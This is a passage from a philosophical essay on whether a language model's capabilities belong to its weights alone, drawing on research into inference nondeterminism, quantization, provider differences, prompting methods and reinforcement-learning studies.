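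It is simpler to count two copies of a model's weights as duplicates if they have the same numbers in the same places and use the same architecture. Physical likeness is too strict a standard, because the same file can be on a magnetic disk and in a memory chip. Defining duplicates this way fits Harding and Sharadin's practice of identifying a model by the function it computes, although they grant that, strictly speaking, implementations on particular hardware do the computing.

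### Four properties of a copy

Two byte-identical copies of a model's weights are duplicates, even if one is stored on a disk and the other is running with tools. A quantized copy is not a duplicate of either, because quantization rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits. This saves memory and usually makes the model run faster, but it slightly changes the weights. If the quantized copy performs worse than the other two, that doesn't show that capabilities are extrinsic, just as a thin glass breaking more easily than a thick one doesn't show that fragility is extrinsic.

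Whether the copies share a property depends a lot on which property it is:

| Property | Stored copy and running copy | Original and compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Same | Same |
| Scores that exact arithmetic would give for a certain input | Same | Usually a little different |
| Expected result on a fully specified test | Same | May differ |
| What the copy can do as now deployed | Different | Depends on where each one runs |

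The number of parameters is intrinsic on any account. So are the scores that the architecture's operations would give without any rounding. The stored copy has these scores even though no machine has computed them, just as a written sum has an answer before anyone works it out.

A model's test result is like a person's weight in Earth's gravity, which any exact duplicate of that person would share. If the test description specifies the prompt, tools, temperature, software and machine, it fixes the circumstances, and a stored copy would do as well as the running one if someone ran it under the same conditions. When the temperature is above zero, the copies have the same probability of each result, though their actual results may differ by chance. But test reports rarely specify everything, and a difference in anything they omit could make two copies score differently.

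A copy's capabilities as currently deployed are extrinsic. The running copy can look up today's weather and the stored one cannot, and the running copy would lose this ability if an administrator disconnected its browser. The stored copy can also look up the weather in the sense that it would succeed with a browser attached, but that sense concerns what it could do in circumstances the speaker has chosen, rather than what it can do where it is.

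### The same weights on a busy server

In principle, then, exact copies share everything except what depends on deployment. The practical question is how much a running copy's behavior depends on details that descriptions usually leave out. Many of these details concern the inference code, the software that loads the weights, does the arithmetic and picks each token.

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. At that setting the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was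 born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The scores a model gives to possible next tokens can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. Usually this makes no difference to the answer, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

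The researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This rules out the weights, the prompt and the temperature as sources of the variation. The fix slowed the server, so a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers have since built the idea into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

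Queens is in New York City, so both versions of the sentence are right, and the 80 answers don't show differences in ability. Evidence of a difference would be, for example, a problem that the model reliably solves when the server is quiet and reliably gets wrong when it is busy. The experiment did not test for this, and rounding errors this small seem more likely to change the wording of an answer than to take away a skill.

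Faulty inference code can do more damage. In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints entirely to three bugs in the company's infrastructure. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. This bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it. Another bug occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

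The remaining bug is the most relevant to whether exact copies share all their capabilities. To save time, the code found the highest-scoring tokens by an approximate method. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes gave completely wrong results, and its behaviour changed depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug did not affect other copies of these models running at the same time on different kinds of chip.

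Anthropic's account of its own failure gives no figure for how much worse the answers were. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A copy's test results can therefore stay much the same while the tokens it produces change, which is one reason to treat test performance and token output as separate properties.

A later episode involved no fault in the inference code at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the company's programming tool:

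- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium.
- On 26 March, they introduced a bug that made the tool discard Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour.
- On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as a result.

Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights had not changed either. This was very nearly an accidental run of the duplication test, because the same weights performed better in one setting than in another.

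When Claude Code's reasoning effort was lowered to medium, the copies behind it could still perform at high effort, because users could turn the setting back up with a command, though most did not. The bug that discarded reasoning did reduce what the copies could do as deployed, because users could not get that reasoning back. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

### The same name on different servers

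Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model. Customers cannot inspect the weights, so when they assume the copies are identical, they are relying only on the model's name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check from outside whether a company's service produces the same distribution of text as a model's published weights. An auditor sends each prompt to the service ten times and sends the same prompts to a machine running the published weights. The main version used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. The auditor then compares the answers character by character. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the two distributions differ.

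They applied the test to 31 services that nine companies were running in the summer of 2024, all for models in Meta's Llama family, and eleven failed. Some failed by a wide margin. By their measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. The paper discloses that Liang had co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test.

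The auditor cannot tell from a failure what the company changed. The company may have compressed the weights, trained them further, added a hidden watermark to the text, or made a mistake in the code that picks tokens. The eleven failures are therefore good evidence that services with the same name can behave differently, but only weak evidence that identical weights can.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that instances of the same model can look far apart on this measure, even when one of them comes from a reputable provider, and attributes the difference to their use of different inference software. This makes the test less reliable for catching cheats. But the false alarms are more relevant than the correct detections to whether exact copies share capabilities, because they suggest that inference software alone can change the distribution of a model's answers enough for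 a statistical test to detect.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes repeatedly sampling output from companies that serve the same named model. Each company's samples resembled its own earlier ones more than any other company's, so an auditor could tell from the text alone which company was running the model. The result doesn't show whether the companies used the same weights.

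Gao, Liang and Guestrin compressed several models and found that their test usually detected the 8-bit and 4-bit versions but had much more trouble with the 16-bit ones. In the audit, they accepted either the full 32-bit weights or the 16-bit version as genuine, since both are in common use. So people already count a model as the same after some rounding, and how much is a matter of convention. Heavier rounding can be destructive. On a set of programming problems, a 4-bit Llama-3.1 8B produced nonsense, such as a word followed by a row of exclamation marks.

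*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Thirteen used 16-bit numbers and six used 8-bit ones. On average, the 8-bit services scored 5.5 percentage points lower on 500 mathematics problems and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The 8-bit services may have differed in other ways, so the lower precision may not explain the whole gap. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving the widest gap on the AIME as 12.5 points in one passage and 9.5 in another.

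If the averages are roughly right, they show why it's hard to say whether a compressed copy "has" the original's capabilities. Suppose evaluators credit a model with a capability if it solves at least half of a set of problems. A model that solves 53% has the capability, but a compressed copy that does 5.5 points worse solves 47.5% and lacks it, although the two are almost equally good. It's more sensible to say that the copy has slightly less of the same capability, which the latent-trait approach can express but a yes-or-no definition can't.

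Companies that host a model also set limits that have little to do with its weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied data from late 2025 on companies that host open-weight models. Services offering a model under the same name differed in speed, reliability and the length of input they accepted. If a contract is longer than a service accepts, the copy there cannot answer questions about the whole of it, whatever its weights. Li and colleagues did not check whether the services gave equally good answers. They conclude that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using, and they define a service by its provider and the time of measurement as well as the model.

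### Law, part or surroundings

Whether any of this counts against the intrinsic view depends on how one classifies the inference code. With the bug in Anthropic's token-picking code, for example, one copy of the weights could be on an affected server and an identical copy on an unaffected one.

Capabilities could still be intrinsic in Lewis's sense if we treated the code that runs the weights as a law of nature. Lewis claimed only that duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions, so two copies run by different code could differ in capabilities, just as two identical eggs could differ in fragility in worlds with different physics. The analogy has some merit, since numbers in a file do nothing until some rule determines how they are used. But the same laws apply everywhere in a world, whereas two servers in one building can run different code, and an engineer can quickly change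 it. If a change of code counts as a change of law, so could the arrival of Willie's big brother, and Lewis's principle would no longer rule out anything.

Another option is to say that the capability belongs to the weights and code together. The two copies are then not duplicates, because one has a faulty part, so the difference between them is compatible with the intrinsic view. On this reading, someone who downloads the weights has only part of the thing that has the capability, and each bug fix creates a new thing with the capability. Harding and Sharadin's rule, which counts a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed, would also exclude most inference code, because evaluators test the same weights on many companies' servers.

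If the code belongs to the surroundings, the two copies are duplicates that behave differently, so what each can do as deployed is extrinsic. But a defender of the intrinsic view can reply that both copies have the capability and the bug only interferes with it, as packing protects a glass without making it less fragile. This fits what the engineers did, since they looked for the fault in the code and, once they had corrected it, expected the old performance to return without retraining.

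The code that carries out the architecture's operations has to count as part of the model, because without those operations the weights define no function. Rounding, batching and the choice of server look much more like part of the model's surroundings, since they vary between requests while people still call it the same model.

With this division, the intrinsic view has a clear answer about bugs and rounding errors. Exact arithmetic sets the standard for what the weights should compute, and a method for finding the highest-scoring token either finds it or doesn't. No comparable standard exists for how much a model should reason before it answers, or which instructions should come before a question. Anthropic's engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning and then raised it again, and neither setting was an error in computing the function. If two copies perform differently only because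 of such a choice, the function alone does not determine which performance better measures what the weights can do.

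## If a capability shows only with the right prompt, do the weights have it?

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made large language models much better at arithmetic by changing the prompt. They put eight worked examples before each question, with every step written out. One example explains that Roger started with 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11, where an ordinary example would give only the answer, 11. The models then wrote out steps for new questions too, and the largest models' scores more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

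Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of this improvement without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its working, and then prompted it for the answer. On MultiArith, another set of word problems, this raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%. The same sentence also sharply improved the results of the larger versions of the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. If OpenAI had not altered those weights in the meantime, the improvement came from a prompting method that researchers worked out two years later.

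### Trigger or ingredient?

One can see the added sentence as a stimulus that triggers an ability already in the weights, since it contains no arithmetic and would suit almost any question. It also has to encourage reasoning. The model scored 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" in its place and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with no added sentence. The model writes the working itself, and the working matters. When Wei and colleagues got models to write a row of dots instead of steps, or to give the steps after the answer, scores stayed about the same as with standard prompting.

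The plain prompt was also less neutral than it seems. It ended with words such as "The answer is", which pushed the model to answer at once. So perhaps the plain prompt hid an ability that the new sentence allowed the model to show.

Someone who sees the prompt as an ingredient can reply that knowing how to approach a problem is part of being able to solve it, and here the researchers chose the approach. Similarly, a pupil who gets sums right only when a teacher keeps reminding her to show her working has not quite learned to do them.

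Worked examples help more than the sentence does. The same model scored 93.0% on MultiArith with eight step-by-step examples and 33.8% with examples that showed only questions and answers. It scored 27.0% with step-by-step examples from a test of common sense, but those examples ended in a letter instead of a number, so the low score may have had little to do with arithmetic.

Eight step-by-step examples improved the score by about 75 points, and the sentence alone improved it by 61. This suggests that the content of the examples accounts for roughly a fifth of the 75-point improvement.

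Both sides can agree on all of this, because the same weights can have a different disposition for each prompt. Even a prompt that contains the answers reveals a disposition to copy them. The two sides disagree about which of these dispositions to call the ability to solve arithmetic problems.

### Measuring what the prompt supplies

One way to decide is to measure how much information about the task the prompt carries. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which estimates how far researchers have fitted their methods to a particular test, puts English text at about one bit per character. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) "Let's think step by step." has 25 characters, so it carries about 25 bits. On a 100-question multiple-choice test with ten equally likely options per question, each answer carries about 3.3 bits, so a 25-bit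 prompt could give away at most seven answers. If the prompt raised a model's score by 60 questions, most of the improvement would have to come from the weights.

Searching for a good prompt can also add information about the answers to the prompt. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and choosing the best by score adds at most 4 bits. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a slightly better sentence, which raised the score from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Even a search through a million candidates adds no more than about 20 bits.

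However, a short prompt can help a lot if it states a general method. Anwar and colleagues' example, an explanation of multiplication by repeated addition, might take only a couple of sentences, but the method works for every pair of whole numbers. Counting characters would give the weights nearly all the credit for the answers, which seems wrong if the model had not already learned to multiply.

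It seems fairer to count only what the weights would not have produced themselves. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* does something similar for training examples. An answer takes few bits to encode if the model already gives it a high probability, and many if the probability is low. Suppose that a model, when asked how to multiply, suggests repeated addition one time in eight. Explaining the method to that model supplies 3 bits. If it would suggest the method one time in a billion, the explanation supplies about 30. On this measure, the steps that a model writes for itself count as zero bits. The measure still depends somewhat on prompting, because the wording of the question affects how likely the model is to suggest the method.

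Some prompting methods supply almost no information. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice. Most language models process each token using earlier tokens but not later ones, so a second copy lets every part of the prompt draw on every other part. When they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th, repeating the prompt raised its score from 21.33% to 97.33%. They designed this task to show the effect, but across 70 combinations of models and tests, most of them using standard tests, repetition significantly improved the score in 47 and significantly lowered it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

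In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating only the question up to five times never improved the scores of GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3 by more than two points. The benefit may therefore come from repeating the material the question is about.

Repetition does give the model more to compute with, as writing out steps does. Somebody who can do a sum only on paper has a real ability, but a more limited one than somebody who can do it in their head. Bits do not measure this kind of help, so a description of what a model can do should also state how much room it had for working.

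### Writing the claim as a formula

"These weights can do φ" leaves out a threshold for success and a range of methods. With both included, the claim is:

θ can do φ if and only if S(θ, φ, e) ≥ τ for some method e in E

Here θ is the weights and φ is the task. S is the share of φ problems that the weights are expected to solve with method e, τ is the threshold, and E is the set of methods that count. A method consists of a way of prompting, the settings and the number of attempts. The method must be the same for every problem, because otherwise an evaluator could put each problem's answer in its prompt.

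Two exact copies of the weights have the same expected score with any fully specified method, so if E is a fixed list of methods, either both copies reach τ or neither does. But E can also mean "the methods now available", which refers to different things at different times and places, as "the contents of the pocket" did on its non-rigid reading. One copy can then reach τ while the other does not, because its owner knows a method that the other owner doesn't.

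In the invented example, the original weights find 20% of the security flaws when asked a plain question and 60% when also given worked examples. Suppose τ is 50% and nobody thinks of using worked examples until a year after release.

| What E contains | Can the weights do it on release day? | And a year later? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plain question | No (20%) | No (20%) |
| The plain question and worked examples | Yes (60%) | Yes (60%) |
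| Whatever methods people know at the time | No (20%) | Yes (60%) |

The answer changes only in the bottom row, although the weights stay the same throughout.

Someone who prefers a fixed E does not have to know every future method. They could let E contain every possible prompt, as Harding and Sharadin's definition does if it covers all possible background conditions. Some prompts contain the solutions, so this is too generous without a further restriction, such as Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. Another restriction is to let E contain every prompt that supplies less than a certain number of bits about the task. This set is also fixed, so weights that reach the threshold with one of those prompts have the capability from the day training ends, even if nobody ever finds the prompt. Each choice of threshold and limit on bits defines a different capability, and all of these capabilities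 are intrinsic.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes base models that can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though successful attempts are infrequent. The evaluators therefore count a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

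This way of counting suits the search for security flaws, because an intruder can try each attack and see whether it works. For other tasks, somebody has to recognise the right answer, and choosing one attempt out of 32 supplies up to 5 bits of information per problem. Over five problems, that can be as much as the prompt "Let's think step by step" supplies for an entire test.

A method that helps on one task can hurt on another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that longer reasoning in the worked examples generally raised scores on a standard set of mathematics problems. On harder problems, the examples could restrict how long the models reasoned, so the evaluators left them out.

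### Unread tablets

On the view in the bottom row of the table, weights are like McKitrick's hieroglyphic tablet, which became decipherable in its vault when scholars learned to read the script. Frozen weights likewise gain a capability when somebody invents the right prompt. Both are mere Cambridge changes, but the gain can still matter a great deal, because people who already have the file can now do something with it that they couldn't do before.

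Those who think the weights had the capability all along can answer that the tablet always contained its text, and that the scholars only discovered how to read it. Comparing the amount of information in the key with the amount in the text supports this answer. Given a long enough key, anybody can "decipher" random scratches as the first act of *Hamlet* by listing which letter each scratch stands for, but that key contains the whole act. What the scholars learned takes up far less space than all the inscriptions it made readable, so most of the content must have come from the inscriptions. By the same reasoning, if adding one general sentence to the prompt makes a model solve hundreds more problems, the weights must already have contained most of what solving them requires.

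This seems right about where the content was, but it does not settle what "decipherable" means. A collector who asked in 1790 whether his tablet was decipherable probably wanted to know whether anyone could read it to him, and the true answer was no. Suppose an evaluator reports on release day that the invented model cannot find half of the security flaws. If E is a fixed list that includes worked examples, the report is false, though the evaluator may have done nothing wrong. If E means the methods available at the time, the report is true but goes out of date a year later, so people who rely on it need to know when it was written and which methods the evaluator tried.

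### A capability that came before the prompt

Researchers can rarely check whether a capability was present before the prompt that revealed it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) set up a case where they could. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested at many points during training whether the models could draw small blue circles, which were not among the training images.

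The researchers tried to get the model to produce the small blue circles in three ways. They made a plain request in the format used in training. They exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by entering (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) for the amounts of red, green and blue instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). They also adjusted the model's internal activity directly. In all five training runs, exaggeration and direct adjustment worked from about 6,000 training steps. The plain request worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

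The same methods failed before about 6,000 steps. If exaggerating the colour had supplied the whole ability, it should have worked on the earlier weights too. So the weights had changed in a way that mattered before plain requests could reveal it. The exaggeration may still have contributed something, just as a chess hint can contribute to a player's move even though it helps only people who can play. Park and colleagues also took the part of the network that processes the request from the end of training and put it into weights from earlier in training. Plain requests then succeeded at about the same stage as the other two methods, so the later training seems mainly to have connected the request to something the model could already do.

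The experiment used tiny pictures and very simple concepts, but Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of faces. Their training photographs included no women with hats, and after two million training steps the model still failed to produce them from plain requests. Adjusting the model's internal activity did produce them.

However, they define a capability as independent of how anyone elicits it, which amounts to choosing a large E from the start. Someone who counted only plain requests would say the capability appeared at 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others. Their claim that no method works before the turning point also covers only the methods they tried.

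### Methods nobody has found yet

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how many times more training computation developers would have needed to match the improvement from each later discovery. A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights gained more on GSM8K from writing out its reasoning than from growing to 540 billion weights, so the technique was equivalent to about nine times the training computation. Worked examples were equivalent to more than 26 times the training computation on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but only about twice on two other tests.

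Davidson and colleagues used published results, not new experiments, and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also found that step-by-step prompting helped newer models less, possibly because developers had started to train the method into the weights. Leviathan and colleagues note that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason often learn to repeat parts of the user's request. When they asked the models in their own study to think step by step, sending the prompt twice significantly improved performance in only 5 of 28 tests and significantly reduced it in one. When a plain question brings out nearly the same performance as a clever prompt, it makes little difference whether E includes the clever prompt.

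People also keep finding new ways to use existing weights. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a procedure that changes only how the software picks tokens. It favours answers that are likely as a whole, whereas lowering the temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4. Raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives the likelier answer about 84%. Doing this exactly for every possible answer is infeasible, so the procedure approximates it. When allowed one attempt per reasoning problem, base models using the procedure did as well as models trained with a leading form of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The procedure needs more computation but no outside information about which answers are right.

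*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes a further refinement and compares it with four recent procedures of this kind, three of them from 2026. It uses three sets of public weights, two of them from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. Anyone who downloaded those two in 2024 now has several new ways to use them, though the files have not changed.

Nobody can list E a year in advance, because it may include methods that people have yet to discover. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which means lowering τ so that the developer takes precautions at a lower level of capability than the one that seems dangerous. In the invented example, a developer who thought 50% dangerous and acted at 20% would have taken precautions on release day. But the same buffer would have failed on MultiArith, where a version of GPT-3 scored 17.7%, below the 20% threshold, and then 78.7% with one added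 sentence.

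## If a capability shows only after further training, did the original weights have it?

A better prompt can improve performance without changing the weights, but further training changes the weights. In the invented example, the original network found at best 60% of the security flaws, and the further-trained one found 85%. Because the two networks are not duplicates, they can differ in capability even if every capability is intrinsic. This leaves open what the trained network's score shows about the original.

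### Lewis's answer

On Lewis's analysis, the original network lacked the capability. It resembles the dead wire that the electro-fink makes live on contact, which lacks the disposition to conduct even though it would conduct if touched. If an evaluator always trains a network before questioning it, the network would succeed if tested, but only because the training supplies the causal basis for its success.

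The answer is the same if most of the basis was there already. Suppose that finding the flaws takes a knowledge of programming, which the original weights have, and a habit of tracing every input, which training adds. Like Lewis's glass with only one of the two features needed for breaking, the network lacks the disposition. (Retraining a network after safety training is a harder case, because the original basis may still be there.)

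*Finkish Dispositions* also describes a fragile glass that would swap the basis of its fragility for a different one when struck. The glass would break, but the breaking would not manifest the fragility it had before the blow. Similarly, a network might solve a problem by one method before training and by another afterwards. The later success would then not manifest the earlier ability.

Lewis's wire remains the same wire when it goes live. A list of numbers, such as a model's weights, cannot change in this way, because altering one number gives a different list. If fine-tuning produces a second model, as Harding and Sharadin hold, then strictly speaking the first model never gains anything, and only the second has the capability.

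### A disposition to learn

Someone who thinks the original weights had something relevant can say they had a disposition to acquire the capability. Lewis's analysis allows for this, with a certain course of training as the stimulus, acquiring the capability as the response, and the network's present weights and architecture as the basis. Two exact copies share this second-order disposition if the course of training is the same for both.

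Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *On the Soul*. A child who has not studied grammar is potentially a knower because human beings can learn it. An adult who has studied it is potentially a knower in a stronger sense, since she can use her knowledge whenever she likes. She is actually using it when she recognises a particular letter. The original network is like the child, and the trained network, stored on a disk, is like the adult when she is not using her knowledge.

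In a 2015 book on potentiality, the philosopher Barbara Vetter uses the term "iterated potentiality" for a potentiality to acquire another potentiality. For example, someone who has never held a violin cannot play it, but she can learn to. There can also be more than one step. A network that learns nothing from hard problems might learn from them after training on easier ones.

Vetter also holds that potentialities come in degrees, and the second-order answer depends on this. With enough data, a large network that starts from random weights could learn nearly anything the trained model can do, so the mere ability to acquire a capability hardly distinguishes one network from another. But networks differ in how much training they need. If one needs ten examples and another needs ten million, the first was much closer to having the capability.

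### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A higher score afterwards could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now regularly finds solutions it used to find only occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, distinguished these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In one experiment, they trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

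| Training steps | Solved on a single attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of success on one attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, and conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. But a model trained by distillation, in which it learns to imitate a stronger model's long solutions, performed well above its base model however many attempts they allowed.

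Their evidence for a narrowing is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all the trained models did slightly better than the base model's 96.2% at 256 attempts on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Three of them also did slightly better on the 821 problems. These differences are too small to show a new ability, but they don't show a loss.

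With so many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries and would solve, on average, about 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 competition. The base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

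To address this risk, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could guess without working, and read its working on the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Setting aside one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the other six.

Even so, one of the two base-model solutions printed as correct reaches its answer through two mistakes that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The programming results are more convincing, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

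A later experiment supports their main claim on easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before further training and answered correctly afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the model without the further training solved all 29 at least once.

### Two successes in a hundred

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 87%. Whether the model can solve the problem depends on what happens to the incorrect answers.

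If the user can easily check each answer, as an intruder can, the weights comfortably pass a 50% threshold with 100 attempts. If she cannot, she has no way to tell which two or so of the 100 answers are right. The weights have a strong disposition to succeed at least once in 100 attempts but a weak one to succeed on the first.

The 2% also has to be compared with chance. Random guessing scores 2% on a question with 50 options, but would almost never produce a long program that works. If the 2% is an average over many problems, it could also describe very different models. One that solves each problem on 2% of its attempts will solve about 87% of them at least once, given 100 tries at each, while one that always solves two problems in every hundred and never solves the others will still have solved only 2%.

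The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports some researchers' argument that this kind of reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's abilities, because it never introduces a choice of token outside the base model's distribution. But the usual sampling formula gives every token some probability, so the distribution includes every text, even proofs that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues concede that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, and rely on their base models succeeding within a realistic number of attempts. That seems right, but whether a model has a capability then depends on how many attempts count as realistic.

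How often a model already solves a problem also limits what reinforcement learning can teach it. A common method has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt by how far it beats the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every attempt fails, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts in a group, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces a success in about 15% of groups, but one that it solves once in a million attempts almost never does. We would therefore expect this method to produce Yue and colleagues' results, which leave open whether other kinds of reinforcement learning could add capabilities.

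### Problems that the base model never solves

Researchers on the 2025 ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project disputed the claim that such training adds nothing. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, they argued that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the models had really begun to explore.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tested two versions of the ProRL model on 115 high-school mathematics problems. The model they were trained from had failed to solve any of these problems in 1,024 attempts at each. With the same number of attempts, the first version solved nine and the second, which had trained for longer, solved eleven.

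Luck may account for some of these. If a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 60% chance that it fails all of its first 1,024 attempts, and then a 40% chance that the unchanged model succeeds at least once in the next 1,024. Another reinforcement-learning model, whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21 of the 99 problems that its starting model had failed. Two distilled models solved much larger shares, 59% and 66%, of the problems their base models could not solve, although their training also differed in other ways.

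In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present much clearer evidence of a new ability. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, the starting model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, for the reason Cai and colleagues give.

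Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all of the test problems. The original weights seem to have lacked this capability. The training had to supply a lot, including 742 practice puzzles from the same family and a reward that guided the model towards solutions it never reached by itself.

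Cai and colleagues gave models less outside instruction. They found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in many attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, averaged over five models and three tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A little well-targeted instruction therefore seems to let a model solve more problems. On Lewis's analysis, the original weights could not solve these extra problems, but they were close to being able to.

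### How much did the training supply?

The number of examples the training needed is evidence about what the original weights contained. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training a small math model on a single problem could raise its score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on 1,209 problems did. Other single problems gave similar results. One problem cannot contain the knowledge needed to solve 188 more test problems, so most of that knowledge must have been in the original weights.

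The model trained extensively on its one example, attempting the problem 1,024 times at every step for well over a thousand steps. The original score of 36.0% may also have understated what the model could do. Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement may come from putting the answer in the expected format. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27.4 points.

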